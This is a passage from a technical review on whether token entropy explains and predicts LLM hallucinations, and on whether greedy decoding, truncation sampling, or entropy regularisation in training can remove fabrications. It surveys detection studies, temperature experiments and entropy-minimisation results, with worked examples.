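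The experiments covered four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. A separate model judged whether each answer was false, and it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. The AUROC of the Entropy Production Rate ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.63 to 0.68 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares an answer with ten further samples, scored 0.70 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.59 to 0.66 on WebQuestions, so the extra samples brought no clear benefit.

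Moslonka and colleagues then trained a weighted version on labeled TriviaQA answers. It learns how much weight to give the entropy contributed by the most probable token, the second most probable, and so on. It also uses the highest contributions in the answer, because the model may fabricate at a single uncertain token. Training raised the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86 on TriviaQA, but only to between 0.65 and 0.73 on WebQuestions, which the detector had not trained on. They warn that such methods can raise false alarms when a model's uncertainty is about phrasing, especially at the start of an answer.

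Villani and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with ten models and eight question sets. Their Calibrated Entropy Score combines the average token entropy of an answer with its maximum:

score = √(F(average) · F(maximum))

F(h) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers whose entropy is h or less. If an answer's average token entropy is higher than that of 60% of the reference tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 99%, its score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or 0.77. The reference set can be made up of answers known to be correct or, if nobody has checked them, all the available answers.

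They collected 500 answers for each combination of model and question set, and GPT-4.1-nano judged which were false. For two of the models, the AUROCs of the unlabeled version and of semantic entropy were:

| Question set | Llama-3-8B, Calibrated Entropy Score | Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy | GPT-4o-mini, Calibrated Entropy Score | GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
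| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

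All of these scores are above chance, though some only barely. The Calibrated Entropy Score did better than semantic entropy on every question set with GPT-4o-mini, but the difference was not statistically significant across all 80 combinations of model and question set. Some individual scores are also imprecise because they are based on few false answers, such as 20 out of 500 where a model was wrong only 4% of the time.

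Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers to build the reference set and to calculate the AUROC. This probably doesn't inflate the scores in the table much, because the unlabeled version doesn't use the verdicts on the answers. For these two models, the more elaborate formula always scored within about 0.02 AUROC of length-normalized entropy, a simpler average over the tokens.

The entropies of individual tokens help explain why detection is hard. In 72 of the 80 combinations, the distribution of token entropies differed significantly between false and correct answers. But the typical difference was small. In the median case, the share of tokens below any given entropy differed by at most 10 percentage points between false and correct answers.

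A theorem also shows that the score detects hallucinations almost surely as answers get longer. It assumes that token entropies in false answers are independent draws from a distribution with a higher mean and maximum than in true answers. A confidently repeated error doesn't fit that assumption, so a longer answer won't necessarily make it easier to catch.

### Does the signal weaken in Arabic?

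Most of these experiments used English. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models in English and Arabic on 772 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models answered by greedy decoding. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with a bilingual annotator on 91% of a sample that also included a second Arabic question set.

Alansari and colleagues plotted their entropy measure and found a noticeable difference between false and correct answers in English for most models. In Arabic, the two groups mostly overlapped. The researchers suggest that Arabic's complex word forms and varied phrasing create uncertainty even when an answer is correct.

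This explanation is plausible, but their measure is not the entropy of the next-token distribution. It uses only the probability pₜ of the top token at each of the T steps in an answer:

−Σₜ pₜ log pₜ / log T

A top token with a probability of 0.37 adds 0.37 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.05, even though the model is far less certain in the second case. The paper's description implies that the probabilities should first be rescaled to add up to 1, but then an answer with 99% on the top token at every step would get the same score as an answer with 20% at every step.

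The detection scores do not show a general weakening either. Alansari and colleagues trained detectors only on features derived from token probabilities, including this entropy measure. The detectors' AUROC averaged about 0.64 across the six models in each language. The score fell from 0.73 to 0.65 for the multilingual model Aya but rose from 0.64 to 0.72 for Silma, a model optimized for Arabic.

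Token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic, so an entropy threshold chosen on English answers would probably flag too many Arabic ones. Detectors trained on the models' hidden states had average AUROCs of 0.69 in English and 0.71 in Arabic, somewhat better than detectors trained on token probabilities. The hidden states seem to carry some information about errors that those probability features don't capture.

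### False answers given with high certainty

Low AUROCs could simply mean that entropy is a noisy measure. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for false answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly.

They first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. Then they put the same questions in a different setting. In one prompt, the user sounds like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob is taking a hard test with his smarter classmate Alice, and he only needs to pass. Simhi and colleagues kept the questions that the model now got wrong under greedy decoding, and measured its certainty in three ways:

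- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the probability of the second most likely token
- semantic entropy

The threshold for each measure of certainty was the one that best separated false answers from correct ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the false answers fell on the side of the threshold that counted as certain. The experiments used versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

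Instruction tuning made confident errors even more confident. With the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's false answers had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's were above 0.9. Simhi and colleagues also compared two Gemma models and found that the 27-billion-parameter model was about as certain of its false answers as the 9-billion one, and sometimes slightly more so.

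Any imperfect threshold will class some false answers as confident, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the two prompts produced confident errors on the same questions. They divided the number of questions with confident errors under both prompts by the number with confident errors under either. When they measured confidence by first-token probability, the overlap was between 18% and 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of false answers of the same size. The overlap is greater than chance would produce, so something about particular questions seems to cause confident errors.

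The first-token measure can overstate certainty. In the composer example, the first token, "191", has a probability of 0.78, but the full answer, 1912, has a probability of only 0.70. Semantic entropy covers the whole answer, though, and confident errors also appeared under that measure. The Bob prompt has a different weakness, since a model might give wrong answers because it is imitating a mediocre student, but nothing in the child prompt suggests that role.

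The 10% to 40% range also covers only errors on questions that the model could answer under the plain prompt, not all hallucinations. It leaves out cases where the model has learned something false and assigns it high confidence. Guo and Li's theory of limited memory predicts another kind of confident error, in which a falsehood looks just like a stored fact. The total share of confident errors could therefore be higher or lower, and may differ in newer and larger models.

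These errors limit what any entropy threshold can do. Simhi et al. tested methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low, and every method let through a notable share of the false answers. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also withhold more correct answers. Moslonka et al. and Villani et al. acknowledge the same limitation in their own detectors.

### Why the correlation does not show that entropy is the cause

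Missing knowledge can cause both high entropy and hallucination, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. For example, a model that doesn't know a composer's birth year may spread probability across several years and output a wrong one.

Entropy can predict errors well even when randomness causes none of them, as a made-up example shows. A model answers 1,000 questions by greedy decoding. It knows the answers to 700 of them, has an entropy of 0.05 nats on each, and gets 7 wrong. On each of the other 300 it has an entropy of 2 nats, and it gets 240 wrong. Entropy then predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.95, better than any of the detectors above. Because the decoding is greedy, random sampling caused none of the 247 errors. Concentrating the probability on the top answer to each of the 300 unknown questions would lower the entropy almost to zero, but the model would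 still give the same 240 false answers.

The real experiments partly resemble this example. Villani et al. and Alansari et al. both used greedy decoding, so the errors their detectors found did not come from random sampling. Token entropy still tended to be higher in the false answers.

An experiment by Moslonka and colleagues comes closest to showing how missing information affects entropy. They wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had four models answer with and without the relevant pages. Average token entropy distinguished the answers written without the pages from those written with them, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91 depending on the model. For three of the four models, this was higher than the AUROC for detecting false answers on TriviaQA. The test was small and covered only one report, but it directly varied the information the models had.

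They also found that lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 for one model. They calculated entropy from the original probabilities whatever the sampling temperature, so this entropy predicted errors about equally well when sampling was less random. This fits an explanation based on missing knowledge, although they don't report whether the lower temperature changed the number of errors.

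None of this rules out a causal effect of entropy. A model that knows the answer but gives it only 90% of the probability will sometimes draw a wrong one, and that error does come from sampling. To measure how often this happens, an experiment would have to change the entropy and hold several other things fixed:

- **The model's information.** Supplying the missing pages lowers the entropy and should prevent errors, but it also gives the model the answers. The weights, the prompt and any documents must stay the same.
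- **The ranking of the candidate answers.** If 1921 overtakes 1912 as the top answer, the error rate can change because the model now prefers a different year.
- **The tendency to abstain.** A model that starts saying "I don't know" to hard questions will have lower entropy and make fewer false claims, but the abstentions could explain the whole improvement.
- **The text before the claim.** A different word early in an answer changes every later distribution, including the one from which the model picks the year.

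The experiment would also have to count false claims over many questions, including those on which the model's top answer is wrong, because counting how often the samples disagree would measure only variation. Changing the temperature at a single token meets all four conditions, because it doesn't change the weights or the order of the logits. Training a model to have lower entropy changes the weights, so researchers would need to test separately what the model knows before and after training.

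## Does removing randomness at generation time remove fabrications?

Removing randomness eliminates the fabrications that come from unlucky sampling, but not the false answers that the model ranks first. Models still produce many of these in experiments with greedy decoding.

### How temperature changes entropy

Temperature is the most direct control over randomness. With temperature T included, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

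H = log Z − z̄/T

where Z is now the sum of exp(zᵢ/T) and z̄ is still the average logit, weighted by probability. As T rises, log Z changes at the rate −z̄/T², and z̄ changes at the rate −Var(z)/T², where Var(z) is the variance of the logits under the same weights. When we put these together, the terms in z̄ cancel:

dH/dT = Var(z)/T³

A variance is never negative, so lowering the temperature never raises the entropy. In the composer example, the variance is 0.70 at T = 1, so lowering the temperature to 0.9 reduces the entropy by about 0.07 nats.

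Near zero, the variance shrinks much faster than T³ does. If the top logit leads the second by a gap g, and T is small compared with g, then

H ≈ (1 + g/T) · e^(−g/T)

which goes to zero as T does. The gap between 1912 and 1921 is 1.25, and the four-year distribution behaves like this:

| Temperature | Entropy (nats) | False samples if 1912 is right | False samples if 1921 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
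| 2 | 1.20 | 51% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 9% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Greedy | 0 | 0% | 100% |

So the softmax floor does not prevent a decoder from removing randomness. The floor is positive at any fixed temperature above zero, but if a single token has the highest probability, we can make the entropy as small as we like by lowering the temperature. (If k tokens tie exactly for first place, the entropy tends to log k instead.) Greedy decoding puts 100% of the probability on the top token, so the distribution it draws from has zero entropy however uncertain the model is. Software usually treats a temperature of 0 as a request for greedy decoding, since it can't divide by zero.

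The last two columns move in opposite directions, and calculus gives the general rule. If c is the correct token, its probability changes with temperature at the rate

dp_c/dT = p_c · (z̄ − z_c)/T²

Lowering the temperature makes the correct token more likely when its logit is above the average and less likely when it is below. Over a whole test, the gains on some questions can cancel the losses on others.

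### How many errors can greedy decoding remove?

Suppose a calibrated model assigns the same four probabilities to possible birth years for many composers, with different years for each composer. Greedy decoding then gets 70% of the birth years right. Sampling at T = 1 gets about 54% right, because a sample is as likely to match the true year as it is to match a second sample. Greedy decoding therefore cuts the error rate from 46% to 30%.

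That is an improvement, but 30% of the answers are still false, and no other way of picking a year could lower that rate with the same information.

Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer when the answer takes several tokens. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for 1912, 35% for 1921 and 25% for 1924, and the first token again contains three digits. Greedy decoding then picks "192", which has a probability of 60%, and ends up with 1921 instead of 1912. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that greedy and low-temperature decoding can also reinforce false associations that the model learned in training.

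### Fabrication under greedy decoding

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of temperature. Roig gave 35 open-weight models long documents and asked questions about them at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs for each setting. A program had filled in the documents from a database of made-up facts, so Roig knew exactly what they contained. Some questions were about entities or details that the documents never mention, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

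Seven models that Roig ran on NVIDIA servers fabricated between 1.6% (GLM 4.5) and 28.9% (DeepSeek V3) of their answers to these questions when given about 32,000 tokens of text to read at temperature 0. Random sampling can't explain any of these fabrications, because temperature 0 turns it off.

Roig goes further and argues that temperature 0 can make fabrication worse. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, the lowest fabrication rate came at a higher temperature. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because "a higher temperature" covers three settings and temperature 0 is only one. If temperature made no difference, the three higher settings would win about 75% of the time between them, and they won 53%. Temperature 0 won the other 47%, so if anything it looks like a good choice. (Greedy decoding gives nearly the same answers in all eight runs, so luck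 doesn't average out, and it could come both first and last more often than a quarter of the time.)

Temperature usually had a small effect in either direction. At the shortest document length, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

Greedy decoding did clearly cause one kind of failure. When a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation of itself, a greedy decoder keeps repeating it until the text hits the length limit. Given 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B hit the limit in 14% of its answers at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.6% and 0.05%. Most people wouldn't call these answers fabrications, though they are useless.

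Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with a different method. He also tested models only when they were given the relevant documents, which is a different task from recalling facts.

### Recalling facts at higher temperatures

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested recall without documents. For each of five models and three question sets, they picked 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, and the small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

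This shows that randomness can make a model get facts wrong that it would otherwise get right. It can't show whether greedy decoding is more accurate overall, because the selection excluded questions where the model's most likely answer, such as 1912, was wrong. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall.

Fastowski and colleagues also looked at whether entropy predicts which facts a model loses as temperature rises. They compared the entropy of each original answer with the question's breaking temperature, the lowest temperature at which accuracy dropped below 50%. The correlation averaged −0.48, and was only −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Answers with higher entropy tended to break at lower temperatures, but there were many exceptions. One possible reason is that answers with the same entropy can differ in how far the top token leads the other tokens, and that lead largely determines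 how high the temperature can go before the answer breaks.

Studies that keep the model's wrong answers in the test mostly find smaller effects. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model answered forecasting questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, giving 2,960 answers at each temperature. Accuracy stayed within about a point of 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6, even though the answers became more varied. Over the whole range, agreement between repeated answers fell steadily from 66% to 30%, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50.

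Results on reasoning tests are less consistent. *ClosureBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about when missing information counts as false, compared temperature 1 with temperature 0. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point for four models, but on a narrower measure DeepSeek Pro lost 16 points and DeepSeek Flash lost almost 10. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B describe molecules and found that hallucination scores rose as temperature increased from 0.1 to 0.9. Temperature matters more for some tasks and models than for others, and an overall score may not show the difference.

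Very high temperatures make a model's answers less accurate. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), a Llama-3.1 model sampled without truncation scored 38 to 45 points lower on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 1.3 than at 0.7. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which raises the probability of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens.

Google's guide for Gemini 3 recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may hurt performance on complex tasks, according to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026). Users can still set a lower value, and the researchers ran their main physics test on Gemini 3 at 0.7. When they repeated it at 1.0, the three questions they had singled out as difficult remained so.

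### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Truncation sampling keeps some randomness but excludes the least likely words. Hewitt and colleagues describe a trained model as the true distribution mixed with a little near-uniform smoothing, and they treat truncation as a way to undo the smoothing. Ideally, truncation would keep every word that people might write in a given context and drop every word that has probability only because of the smoothing.

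They demonstrate the problem with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. Without smoothing, its text is locally coherent. With uniform smoothing, the text turns into gibberish soon after the model draws a word that never followed the previous four in training. The model then has a context that didn't appear in training, so its next-word probabilities come only from the smoothing.

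Top-p sampling can cut too much. GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p with a threshold of 0.95 keeps "is" and drops everything else, including "was". Hewitt and colleagues propose eta sampling instead, which keeps a token only if its probability is above

η = min(ε, √ε · e^(−h))

where h is the entropy of the model's distribution. They suggest an ε of about 0.0009, which makes √ε equal to 0.03. Below an entropy of 3.5 nats the cutoff is simply 0.0009, so "was" survives if its probability is above 0.09%. Above 3.5 nats the cutoff falls as the entropy rises, and at 7 nats it is about 0.00003. This lets many words through where many words make sense.

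The rule assumes that high-entropy distributions have less smoothing, and Hewitt and colleagues say this is probably their most tenuous assumption. If the smoothing model holds and its constants are known, the ideal version of the rule admits only words with nonzero probability in the true distribution.

But a word that people might write can still be false, so truncation can leave a plausible false date in place even though it is good at removing gibberish. In the composer example, eta sampling keeps all four years, because even 1924 has a probability of 2%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only 1912 and 1921 and rescales them to 78% and 22%. That lowers the error rate from 30% to 22% if 1912 is right, but raises it from 92% to 100% if 1917 is right.

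### REAL sampling

*REAL Sampling* separates harmful from harmless uncertainty by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models tend to have lower entropy. If entropy after some context keeps falling as models grow, the uncertainty probably comes from missing knowledge. If it stays the same at every size, the next token is probably inherently hard to predict.

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the next-token entropy after many contexts with models of different sizes that trained on the same data. The researchers used the Pythia family, whose largest model in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters.
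2. Train a small model, with 70 million parameters, to predict the curve of entropy against model size from the context alone.
3. Read off the value that the curve approaches as the size goes to infinity. This is the asymptotic entropy. Subtract it from the predicted entropy of the model in use to get the residual entropy, d.
4. Sample with top-p, using a new threshold at every token:

p = exp(−d/τ)

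Here τ is a setting that trades factuality against diversity, and it is separate from the softmax temperature. The curve itself has the form

e(s) = e_∞ + b · (a₀/√x + a₁/x + a₂/x² + …)

where s is the logarithm of the model's size, x is a rescaled version of s, and e_∞ is the asymptotic entropy. All the constants are non-negative, so the curve can never rise with size.

Suppose a model gives our four probabilities, whose entropy is 0.85 nats, to possible birth years for the composer, and the asymptotic entropy is 0.05 nats. The residual entropy is then 0.80 nats. With τ = 2, the threshold is 0.67, so only 1912 survives. If the model gives the same probabilities to four possible first words of a story, the asymptotic entropy might also be 0.85 nats. The residual entropy is then zero, so the threshold is 1 and all four words survive.

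The theory behind the threshold assumes that the model's top tokens are factual and in the right proportions. Let g be their total probability. Their average surprisal is the asymptotic entropy minus log g, and every other token has a surprisal at least as high as theirs. The model's entropy therefore exceeds the asymptotic entropy by at least −log g. This difference in entropy is d, so exp(−d) is at most g. With τ = 1, the threshold is exp(−d), so it never exceeds the ideal threshold, g.

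With other settings, the guarantee is p ≤ g^(1/τ), which is looser when τ is above 1. If g is 0.64 and τ is 2, the threshold could be as high as 0.8, which may let in false tokens. The assumption about the top tokens is a bigger problem for facts, because REAL sampling removes 1921 when it is the right year.

The main test was FactualityPrompts, a benchmark in which a model continues thousands of true and false sentences and a program checks the results against Wikipedia. Pythia 6.9B wrote four continuations for each prompt. At any given level of diversity, REAL sampling produced more factual text than top-p, eta sampling and typical sampling (another truncation method). Removing the asymptotic entropy from the formula made the results worse, which suggests that the extrapolation helps. The small model also improved results for OPT-6.7B, which belongs to a model family it had not been trained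 on.

The human evaluation was less decisive. Two crowd workers judged continuations of each of 100 prompts. On factuality, REAL sampling beat top-p in 26% of comparisons and lost in 20.5%. The difference was not significant, though REAL sampling won significantly more often on overall quality. The researchers also combined it with contrastive decoding, which favors tokens to which a large model assigns much higher probability than a small one does. The combination beat top-p on factuality by 35.5% to 21.5%. But contrastive decoding alone beat top-p by 31% to 19.5%, and the combination beat contrastive decoding alone in 23.5% of comparisons and lost in 23%. Most of the factuality improvement that people noticed seems to have come from contrastive decoding.

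A 70-million-parameter model also can't determine how many screenwriters each film had, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. It can learn that uncertainty is normal at the start of a clause but may signal a fabrication at the start of a name. This helps locate fabrications but doesn't show which name is right.

### Entropy-aligned decoding

A newer method looks at the entropy of what comes next. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, start from the mismatch that Cao and colleagues studied between a model's entropy and its log loss. Their method, EPIC, multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

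exp(−α · F)

and rescales. F is the lookahead entropy, the expected entropy of the next few tokens if the model picks this candidate. In the experiments, a lookahead of four tokens was enough to track the target entropy closely. A positive α favors predictable continuations and a negative α favors varied ones. With α = 0.2, a token with a lookahead entropy of 1 nat gains a factor of e, or about 2.7, over one with 6 nats.

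Ahmed and Singh choose the α that minimizes log loss on held-out text. The slope of the log loss with respect to α is the average F of the tokens in that text minus the average F of the tokens the adjusted model would draw. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the two averages match there. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the best α can't make the log loss worse.

EPIC is designed to match the amount of randomness in human text, which may mean adding some rather than eliminating it. It also has no term for truth, so a false answer with a predictable continuation would score well under a positive α.

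The main experiments covered stories, news summaries and the mathematics problems of GSM8K, but not the recall of facts. On GSM8K the accuracies were:

| Decoding method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 85.4% |
| Greedy | 79.3% |
| Min-p, best setting | 75.6% |
| Top-p, 0.9 or 0.95 | 74.4% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 72.0% |

Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Greedy decoding beat every ordinary sampling method here but still got a fifth of the problems wrong. EPIC's lead over greedy decoding is hard to interpret because Ahmed and Singh used only a random subset of the problems. Every percentage they report matches a whole number of problems out of 82. If the subset had 82 problems, EPIC solved 70 and greedy decoding 65, a difference chance could easily produce.

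### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) had GPT 5.4 assess the quality of engineering requirements and found that its results kept varying between runs at low temperatures. (Its median accuracy was 0.64 at temperature 0 and 0.66 at temperature 1.)

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers to compute each logit, so adding them in a different order can give slightly different logits.

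The same prompt can get slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that this is the main cause of the variation, rather than the common explanation that parallel processors may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Its reason was that repeating exactly the same calculation on a graphics processor normally gives exactly the same result.

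A tiny difference can change a greedy choice only where the top two logits are almost equal. Neither token can then have a probability much above one half, so the entropy at that point is at least about 0.69 nats. The model's entropy therefore affects where greedy answers diverge, even without sampling.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

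The researchers then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built the same idea into their software. The deterministic method is slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the usual method and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic one.

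## Can entropy regularisation in training remove the problem?

An entropy term in the training objective can remove most of the variation in a model's answers, but it can't remove fabrications in general, because it depends only on the model's probabilities, not on which answer is true. The term's sign determines whether it raises or lowers entropy.

### Terms that raise entropy

A network that trains on limited data tends to put nearly all of its probability on a few tokens, which suits the training examples better than it suits new text. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, compare two remedies for this overconfidence. If u is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, the objectives are:

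label smoothing: log loss + β · KL(u ‖ p)

confidence penalty: log loss + β · KL(p ‖ u)

Since KL(p ‖ u) equals log V − H(p), the confidence penalty rewards the model for higher entropy. Label smoothing uses KL(u ‖ p), which is the average surprisal of a token picked uniformly from the vocabulary, minus log V, and is infinite if any token has probability zero. Meister and colleagues prove that label smoothing therefore rules out sparse distributions, which give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. They consider this a drawback because a language model should be able to learn that some continuations never occur.

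The optimum under the confidence penalty also gives every token a nonzero probability, even though the penalty is finite when a probability is zero. Entropy rises infinitely steeply at zero, so giving a tiny probability to a token that had none always improves the objective.

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty can leave very different amounts of probability on wrong tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one is ever right in a given context. At β = 0.05, the wrong tokens have a total probability of 4.8% at the optimum under label smoothing and 0.02% under the confidence penalty. At β = 0.1, the figures are 9% and 22%. In this example, label smoothing at β = 0.05 pushes the model towards an entropy of about 0.74 nats, far above the 0.0043 nats that softmax requires at a logit range of 20.

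In experiments by Meister and colleagues, higher entropy improved machine translation. On one German–English test, the confidence penalty raised normalized entropy from 0.10 to 0.81, where 1 is a uniform distribution. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 35.7 to 37.5. The extra entropy did no harm because these translation systems return the most probable candidate they generate. BLEU doesn't test whether statements are true, but the result shows that a model can spread its probability widely and still rank a good answer first.

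### Lowering entropy with two possible answers

To lower entropy, developers reverse the sign. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. A fraction q of the training examples gives the right answer, and the model gives it probability p. Adding λ times the entropy to the log loss produces

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + λ · H(p)

A positive λ penalizes entropy. At the minimum,

p − q = λ · p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p))

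With λ = 0 the model copies the data, so p = q. Larger values of λ exaggerate whatever preference the data contain:

| λ | Probability of the right answer if the data favor it 60 to 40 | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) | Probability of the right answer if the data favor the wrong one 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 32% |
| 1 | 82% | 0.47 | 0.81 | 18% |
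| 2 | 93% | 0.25 | 1.12 | 7% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.10 | 1.58 | 2% |

No finite λ brings the entropy to zero here, because both answers appear in the data and complete certainty about either would make the log loss infinite. The remaining entropy can be very small, though. The main difficulty is that when the data favor the wrong answer, λ = 1 raises that answer's probability from 60% to 82%.

A strong entropy term can override the data. At λ = 2, the objective has a second, shallower minimum where the right answer has a probability of only 16%, although 60% of the data support it. Gradient descent reaches this minimum if the model initially gives the right answer a probability below about 39%.

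Suppose the favored answer is right 60% of the time across many questions of this kind. Sampling from the original 60–40 distribution then gives false answers 48% of the time. With λ = 1 the error rate falls to about 43.5%, and as λ increases it approaches 40%, which greedy decoding would achieve without retraining.

### Entropy as the only training signal

Recent experiments drop the data term, so the model learns only from its own confidence. In the composer example, the probability-weighted average logit is 3.5, and only the logit for 1912 is above it. A training step that lowers entropy therefore raises the logit for 1912 and lowers the other three, whatever the true year is.

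Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested this idea on models with 7 billion parameters. One method samples an answer to an unlabeled problem and adjusts the weights to lower the entropy at each token along it. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward here is negative entropy, so confident answers win. For comparison, they ran two standard algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, which reward answers that a checker confirms. The average scores were:

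| Training method | Uses checked answers | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning to lower entropy | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning to lower token entropy | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |

These are large gains in mathematics for a method that doesn't train on correct answers. But the researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement learning, so some outside information may have helped. Agarwal and colleagues say the method works when the model's confidence correlates with correctness.

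The same methods did much less for Llama-3.1-8B. Its score on MATH, a mathematics test, rose from 40.6% to at most 42.2%, while RLOO raised it to 52.0%. On Minerva, another mathematics test, every entropy method lowered its score, from 22.4% to about 19%. In predicting which statements a particular person would agree with, a Qwen model's score rose only from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used a similar reward and checked how much of the benefit came from formatting. A model can lose marks for writing a correct answer in the wrong place, so they trained a second version rewarded only for correct formatting. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 15.6% with the format reward and to 27.0% with the entropy reward. On GPQA, the science exam, it rose from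 31.1% to 33.8% with the format reward and to 36.5% with the entropy reward, so formatting accounted for half of that gain.

In most of these tests, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, which has a separate training set, the entropy reward added at most half a point for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but 11 points for a weaker Mistral model. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence can cause the method to "fail catastrophically".

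The gains seem to come from better use of abilities the model already has. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements from a single unlabeled example and about ten training steps, which can hardly have taught a model mathematics. The researchers pretrained their own 7-billion-parameter model on decontaminated text, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gains.

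Lower entropy may not be responsible for all of the improvement either. When Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded answers at random, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five tests rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same as with the format reward, compared with 57.7% for the entropy reward. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang examines an earlier finding that adding a term to raise entropy improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 by about 27 points. Agarwal and colleagues note that this kind of training eventually collapses. But if raising and lowering entropy can both produce large gains on models from the same family, a gain alone doesn't show that the original entropy was causing the errors.

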